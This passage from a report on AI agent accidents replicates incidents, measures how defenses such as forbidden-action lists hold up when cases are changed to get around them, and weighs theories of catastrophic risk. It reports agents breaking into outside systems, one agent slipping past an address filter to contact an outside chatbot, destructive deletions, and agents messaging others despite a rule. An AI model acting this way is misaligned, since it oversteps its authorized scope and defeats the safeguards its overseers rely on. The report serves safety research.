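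Commercial products still made that mistake. When the researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, each product lost the iCloud files in all three sessions. In tests of nine other destructive accidents, neither product caused any harm in 27 sessions. In the Replit case, both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

Probably little of the improvement came from models passing such a test because they had read about the accident. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication, the models identified the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases.

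About half the replications also test a defense taken from the incident report or the vendor's fix. With these defenses, the five models caused harm in only 1 to 7 percent of sessions. The researchers then changed some of the cases to get around the defense. The table shows the results for defenses that check or limit tool calls, such as lists of forbidden actions, narrower credentials and spending caps.

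| Model | Sessions with harm, defense in place | Sessions with harm, case changed to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 (2%) | 7 of 69 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 (4%) | 17 of 76 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 (5%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 30 of 69 (43%) |

In one changed case, a rule barred the agent from certain web addresses, so the researchers moved the data to an address that the rule did not list. GPT-5.6-luna fetched the data every time. The problem is smaller for accidents than these results suggest, because nobody rearranges an ordinary workplace to defeat a safeguard. But workplaces still differ from one another, and a fix that recognizes only the reported command or address will miss the same mistake in another form.

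Effective fixes can also be unpopular. When a simulated user had to confirm consequential actions, no model caused harm, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26 percent), compared with 94 of 234 (40 percent) without a defense. A drop like this gives companies a reason to remove the check, even if it prevents accidents.

### The training pauses of 2026

The largest responses so far came from the companies that develop the models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After finding that its models had entered outside systems, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August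 2026).

These pauses support the second step of the optimistic argument, because both companies interrupted valuable work over known harm that was small compared with a catastrophe. But OpenAI did not pause work after the agents' unauthorized notes in May or the internal outage on 4 July. If small accidents reliably prevented larger ones, one of those events should have prevented the break-in.

The August pause did not end the problem either. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal,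 then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The repeated failures suggest that OpenAI had closed some escape routes but not others. The first pause may still have helped, since more agents might have escaped without it. A pause gives a company time to find the causes, but the benefit depends on what the company changes before resuming.

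An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that removing a shared service is probably a safer and more lasting fix than forbidding its use. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish without a missing key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help on it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything. In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run's instructions also mentioned scoring, which might have encouraged the agents to post.

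### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, the source of this report's numerical threshold for a catastrophe, has since January 2026 also required developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A critical safety incident can be a catastrophe itself, a loss of control or stolen model that injures or kills someone, or, in some cases, a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight.

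A database deletion that injures nobody is not on that list. The duty also doesn't apply to a hosting company such as Railway or to most firms that build agents on someone else's model. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. That requirement might cover a very large deletion, but not a near miss.

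Both laws cover harm that has already happened or come very close, and they send the information to a government office. Neither law collects large numbers of harmless mistakes and passes the lessons to everyone who might repeat them, as aviation's system does. Wang and colleagues' replications could partly serve that purpose for agents. Rerunning the collection on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so a vendor could afford to do it before every release.

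### When fixes can keep up

The optimistic argument is most convincing for mistaken deletions of hosted data. The same wrong-target error can erase a hobby project or a company's accounts, so people can learn the cause of the large losses from the small ones. The owner usually notices, and the hosting company can protect all its customers with one change. If the company also logs deletions that somebody reversed in time, it can learn from those before anyone loses data permanently.

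The argument is much weaker for accidents that injure people. There are hardly any recorded small accidents in which language-model agents controlled dangerous equipment, so there is little to learn from. Nor can people learn from a deleted database how an agent would mishandle a valve or a drug dose. If hospitals and factories adopt agents before many minor accidents have occurred, a serious accident may happen without any earlier warning.

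Even where small and large accidents have the same causes, new hazards can appear faster than a company fixes old ones. Suppose a company has 100 known hazards and fixes 60 of them in a year, while new permissions for its agents add 80. It ends the year with 120, although it fixed more than half of the original hazards.

Software companies can make fixes much faster than refineries can. Railway changed its deletion rule in a week, while the oil industry took almost nine years after Texas City to issue guidance that required safer alternatives to open vent stacks where a vapor cloud could explode. But permissions can spread as quickly as fixes. Anthropic switched the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on a single day.

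To address this problem, CSB recommended after the Texas City explosion that the US workplace-safety regulator make companies review the effect on safety before they cut budgets, reduce staff or reorganize. CSB concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had done such reviews. Twenty years later, this was the only one of the investigation's 26 recommendations still open. A similar rule for agents would require a company, before giving an agent more freedom, to test its backups, check what each credential gives access to and decide who will respond to an alarm.

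## Deciding whether a present mishap points to a catastrophe

A company about to give its agents more freedom will often have a few mishaps to learn from. To judge whether one of them points to a catastrophic accident, it can assume an agent makes the same mistake again and ask how the circumstances would have to differ for that mistake to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

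1. Describe the mistake without naming the system, for example "deleted a storage unit in the belief that it belonged to a test copy".
2. Write down four conditions at the time: the agent's authority, how much anyone could restore, how fast the harm grew compared with how fast somebody could notice and stop it, and how many people depended on the system.
3. Change as few of these conditions as possible until the result crosses the threshold.
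4. Look for a real system that already has the changed conditions, and find out whether an agent holds that authority there or soon will.

Without the last step, a person with enough imagination could connect any deleted file to a disaster.

For financial losses, the first three conditions combine in a simple way:

**loss = (value within reach, or loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it, whichever is smaller) × share that nobody restores**

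Knight Capital's faulty trading software, described earlier, lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that rate, losses would have passed $1 billion after about 98 minutes. Knight didn't have that much to lose, but at a larger firm, slower detection alone would have been enough to cause a loss of that size.

For injuries, the number of people who depend on the system matters more. In Australia's Optus outage, there was very roughly one reported death for every 200 failed emergency calls. At that ratio, 50 deaths would take about 10,000 failed calls. Serious injuries also count toward the threshold, so fewer failed calls could be enough to reach it.

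### PocketOS, the wallet and the blocked deletion

| | PocketOS | Wallet transfer | Blocked mass deletion at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everything in one company's hosting account | One wallet | About 2,000 pods, and training jobs on hundreds of chips |
| Recoverability | The host had a copy outside the agent's reach | Only the recipient could return the tokens | Unknown |
| Speed of harm and detection | Deleted in 9 seconds; the owner alerted the host within 10 minutes | Final at once; the recipient sold within about 15 minutes | Stopped before it ran |
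| People dependent | Car rental firms and their customers | The bot's owner | Research staff |
| Smallest change that crosses the threshold | Records that patients need within hours, with no quick way to restore them | A balance more than 2,000 times larger, in an asset the recipient can sell | A missed check, with emergency services running on the pods |

The PocketOS accident got further than the other two, since only the hosting company's disaster copy prevented a large permanent loss.

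That copy was less dependable than it looks in hindsight. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made nearly the same mistake, described in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer used the same type of request to delete one, but chose the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The employee also mentioned a duplicate thread, so the customer may have received more help elsewhere. Still, PocketOS recovered its data after a type of deletion that another customer was told was permanent.

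The post doesn't mention an agent, so a person may well have made this mistake. If so, this kind of accident can happen without an agent, although agents could make it more common.

A deletion like the one at PocketOS would be catastrophic only if the database held something like a hospital group's medication records and restoring it took longer than staff could safely work from paper. The agent would not need a new kind of authority, because a key that can delete everything in an account works the same way whoever owns the account. Railway has since made slow restoration less likely by delaying deletions for 48 hours.

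For the wallet transfer to become a catastrophe, only the amount of money within the bot's reach would have to change. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the bot and sent the bot 5 percent of the supply. When its session crashed, the bot lost its knowledge of that gift. It later bought a small number of the same tokens to give to a man who had asked for help, but it mistook all of the roughly 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them to him.

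The OECD values the loss at $441,000, but the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The $1 billion threshold is about 2,300 times the OECD's figure and 25,000 times what the recipient got. Giving the bot more thinly traded tokens would not close that gap, but giving it access to a company's bank account might. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders shows that a single payment error can come close to a billion dollars. The bot's limited authority prevents a loss that large, and would continue to do so as long as nobody let an agent release such sums alone.

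For the blocked mass deletion, a forecaster should ask what would have happened if the action classifier had missed it. Anthropic gives no cost, so suppose the jobs used 500 chips at $3 an hour for 30 days. Losing that work would cost about $1.1 million. To lose a billion dollars at the same price, an agent would have to erase about four and a half months of work on 100,000 chips, including every saved copy. Developers normally save copies regularly, so the agent would need much broader authority and the work would have to be much harder to recover.

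The same command could be more dangerous if the pods handled emergency calls, because stopping 2,000 pods could cut people off from ambulances within seconds. But software that manages pods usually restarts them automatically, which might limit the outage to minutes. For 10,000 calls to fail, the restart would also have to fail, and the outage would have to cover a much larger area than the one Optus left without service. So although the blocked deletion is good evidence that agents attempt very large actions, it is weak evidence that such an attempt would be catastrophic.

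### What agents control in hazardous sectors

All three counterfactuals depend on whether agents have authority over systems where people could die or a billion dollars could be lost. The best public evidence concerns the electricity sector, where operators mostly describe agents that give advice.

Every day, California's grid operator, CAISO, has to check hundreds of requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot in which a language model looks for errors in these requests and suggests next steps, and human operators make the final decision. The pilot has since become routine. Khuhro, who works for the company that built the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that agents now analyze more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, before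 the reviewers start work. Some of the agents start without a person, but they analyze and raise alerts, and reviewers still have final authority.

Duke Energy uses agents further from the live grid, in studies of how new power plants would affect it. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that data preparation that took about two weeks now takes hours, and that engineers make the final decisions. Other systems are at an earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a research system for control rooms, and Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. None of these accounts describes an agent that can switch grid equipment by itself.

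Advice can still cause an accident if a reviewer accepts a bad recommendation. Experience with permission prompts suggests that people check less carefully after a long run of harmless requests. But they may read a nightly report more closely than a prompt. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

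Outside electricity, the clearest official statement is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers industrial control in general. It was written by nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA. It sorts a plant's systems into levels, with sensors and machine controllers at the bottom and business networks at the top. Older kinds of prediction software typically work at the lower levels, while language models typically work at the top, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that owners should limit active control by any AI system without a person involved. Companies can ignore this guidance. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI that can change how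 equipment is controlled.

Binding rules are patchier. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, states that the security rules for the North American grid currently allow no cloud service. This is a substantial barrier because most leading models run in the cloud, but it may not last. Khuhro reports that another national laboratory pointed to ways of building compliant cloud-based control-room software. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination.

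Hospitals and payment systems offer less public evidence, but agents there already have some direct authority. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic could renew certain existing prescriptions. A faulty renewal could injure a patient, and the same fault repeated across many patients could injure more than 50. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced ways for agents to pay by card within limits the cardholder sets. Those limits keep each purchase small, and neither scheme lets an agent release payments between banks.

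An agent's formal job description also leaves out the harm it could cause indirectly. Optus lost emergency calls because of a firewall upgrade, the kind of routine maintenance that companies give to coding agents. An agent that isn't allowed to touch a hospital's equipment might still maintain the network the equipment needs. A company that considers only which agents control dangerous machines will therefore underestimate its agents' authority.

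### Perrow and the case for unavoidable accidents

People disagree about how far this authority will grow and whether safeguards will grow with it. The most pessimistic theory of safeguards comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one step triggers the next before anyone can intervene.

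Perrow's main example was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. Because of another reading, operators believed the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. Fixing the valve would have prevented that accident but not one caused by a different combination of faults. Perrow also thought extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact.

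His last argument was that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, and no organization can fully provide both.

PocketOS fits part of this theory. The key was meant for web domains, the deletion request needed no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. The company could have survived any one of these alone. Crane writes that his company did not know what the key could do. He also quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that this "shouldn't be possible", although an employee had told the other customer 11 days earlier that the request deleted volumes permanently. CISA warns of a similar danger in industry, where AI adds complexity and can couple actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure.

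But the PocketOS accident was also fairly easy to fix. A 48-hour delay loosens the coupling between a request and a permanent loss, regardless of why the agent made the request. According to Perrow's theory, this kind of change should help more than adding another warning. Most of the other mishaps described earlier also had short causal chains, and Perrow distinguished accidents with one simple cause from the ones his theory explains.

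The theory would gain support if a company had a severe agent accident after fixing every known cause, especially if a safeguard helped cause it. For example, an agent might respond to a blocked action by finding a more harmful route. If separate databases, keys with narrow permissions and delayed deletion kept preventing severe losses as agents became more widely used, the theory would look less relevant to agents.

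### The reply from high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous, complex work with few serious accidents.

They attributed this to habits that other organizations could learn. Leaders put safety ahead of output, people checked one another's work, and crews trained constantly and reported their own errors. Authority also shifted with the situation, so that on a carrier even a junior sailor who saw a hazard on deck could stop a landing. If that is typical, an organization can have strict routines and still let the person with the best information override them, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

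Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because people had reasons to hide mistakes. But no nuclear weapon detonated by accident, so supporters of the rival theory can cite the same record in its favor.

These habits are hard to form around agents because they take years to build and depend on people who know their equipment well. thezvi notes that Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7. A carrier crew would struggle if its aircraft behaved slightly differently every six weeks. CISA says that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and New York's audit of its utilities also described "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

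A fair test would compare organizations that give the same model similar authority over similar work. If those that run regular drills, report errors openly and let anyone stop the agent had far fewer severe near misses, we could be more confident in the Berkeley researchers' view. Similar rates in organizations with and without these practices would suggest that the technology matters more. Companies don't yet publish the near-miss data needed for this comparison.

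### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reach an optimistic conclusion, but they do so by comparing AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread and come under control as earlier technologies did, whereas Perrow used the word for accidents that a system's design makes inevitable.

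They argue first that what a model can do differs from what it is used for. Companies take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, and longer where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence. They argue second that people can limit the damage from AI without making it perfectly reliable, since engineers already build safe systems from unreliable parts by restricting access, monitoring behavior and adding automatic cutoffs. They also expect some careless companies to suffer in the market, as happened among developers of self-driving cars, but they think regulation is needed where an accident would harm others.

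Grid operators' current practice fits this view well. They started with a pilot, limited agents to giving advice and kept people in charge. The PocketOS repair was also ordinary engineering and involved nothing specific to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits software development less well, because adoption there has not been slow. Anthropic reported that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If hazards reach hospitals and utilities mainly through their ordinary computer systems, slow adoption in control rooms will protect them less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

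The view predicts that hospitals and utilities will give agents direct control only after trials, and that severe accidents will stay rare as use grows. Outsiders can check whether this happens. A utility that let an agent operate equipment before testing its safeguards would be evidence against the view.

### Why a clean record may offer little comfort

A fourth group agrees with thezvi that the lack of a disaster is little reassurance. If agents have never controlled anything whose failure would be catastrophic, the lack of a catastrophe is mainly evidence about the restrictions on them.

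A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a record can prove. Suppose that, with wide access to hazardous systems, dangerous agents would cause 0.2 catastrophes a year and safe ones 0.01. If agents have only 1 percent of that access today, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.8 percent for dangerous agents and 99.99 percent for safe ones, so such a year hardly helps to tell them apart.

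This argument justifies uncertainty about the agents, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous. It becomes a reason for alarm only if agents are given more permissions faster than people gather evidence about them. A contributor to Energy Central reports that some people in the power industry want rules that would let agents get full electronic access to grid systems, as vetted employees do. The contributor opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a fault in it is gone.

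If regulators adopted such a rule because of a quiet record, they would make the mistake this group fears. A severe near miss soon afterward, with no smaller ones before it, would strongly support the group's view. Several years of agents directly controlling hazardous equipment, with complete logs and no near miss close to the threshold, would count heavily against it. The record so far cannot count heavily against it, because people still make the decisions in the cases operators have described.
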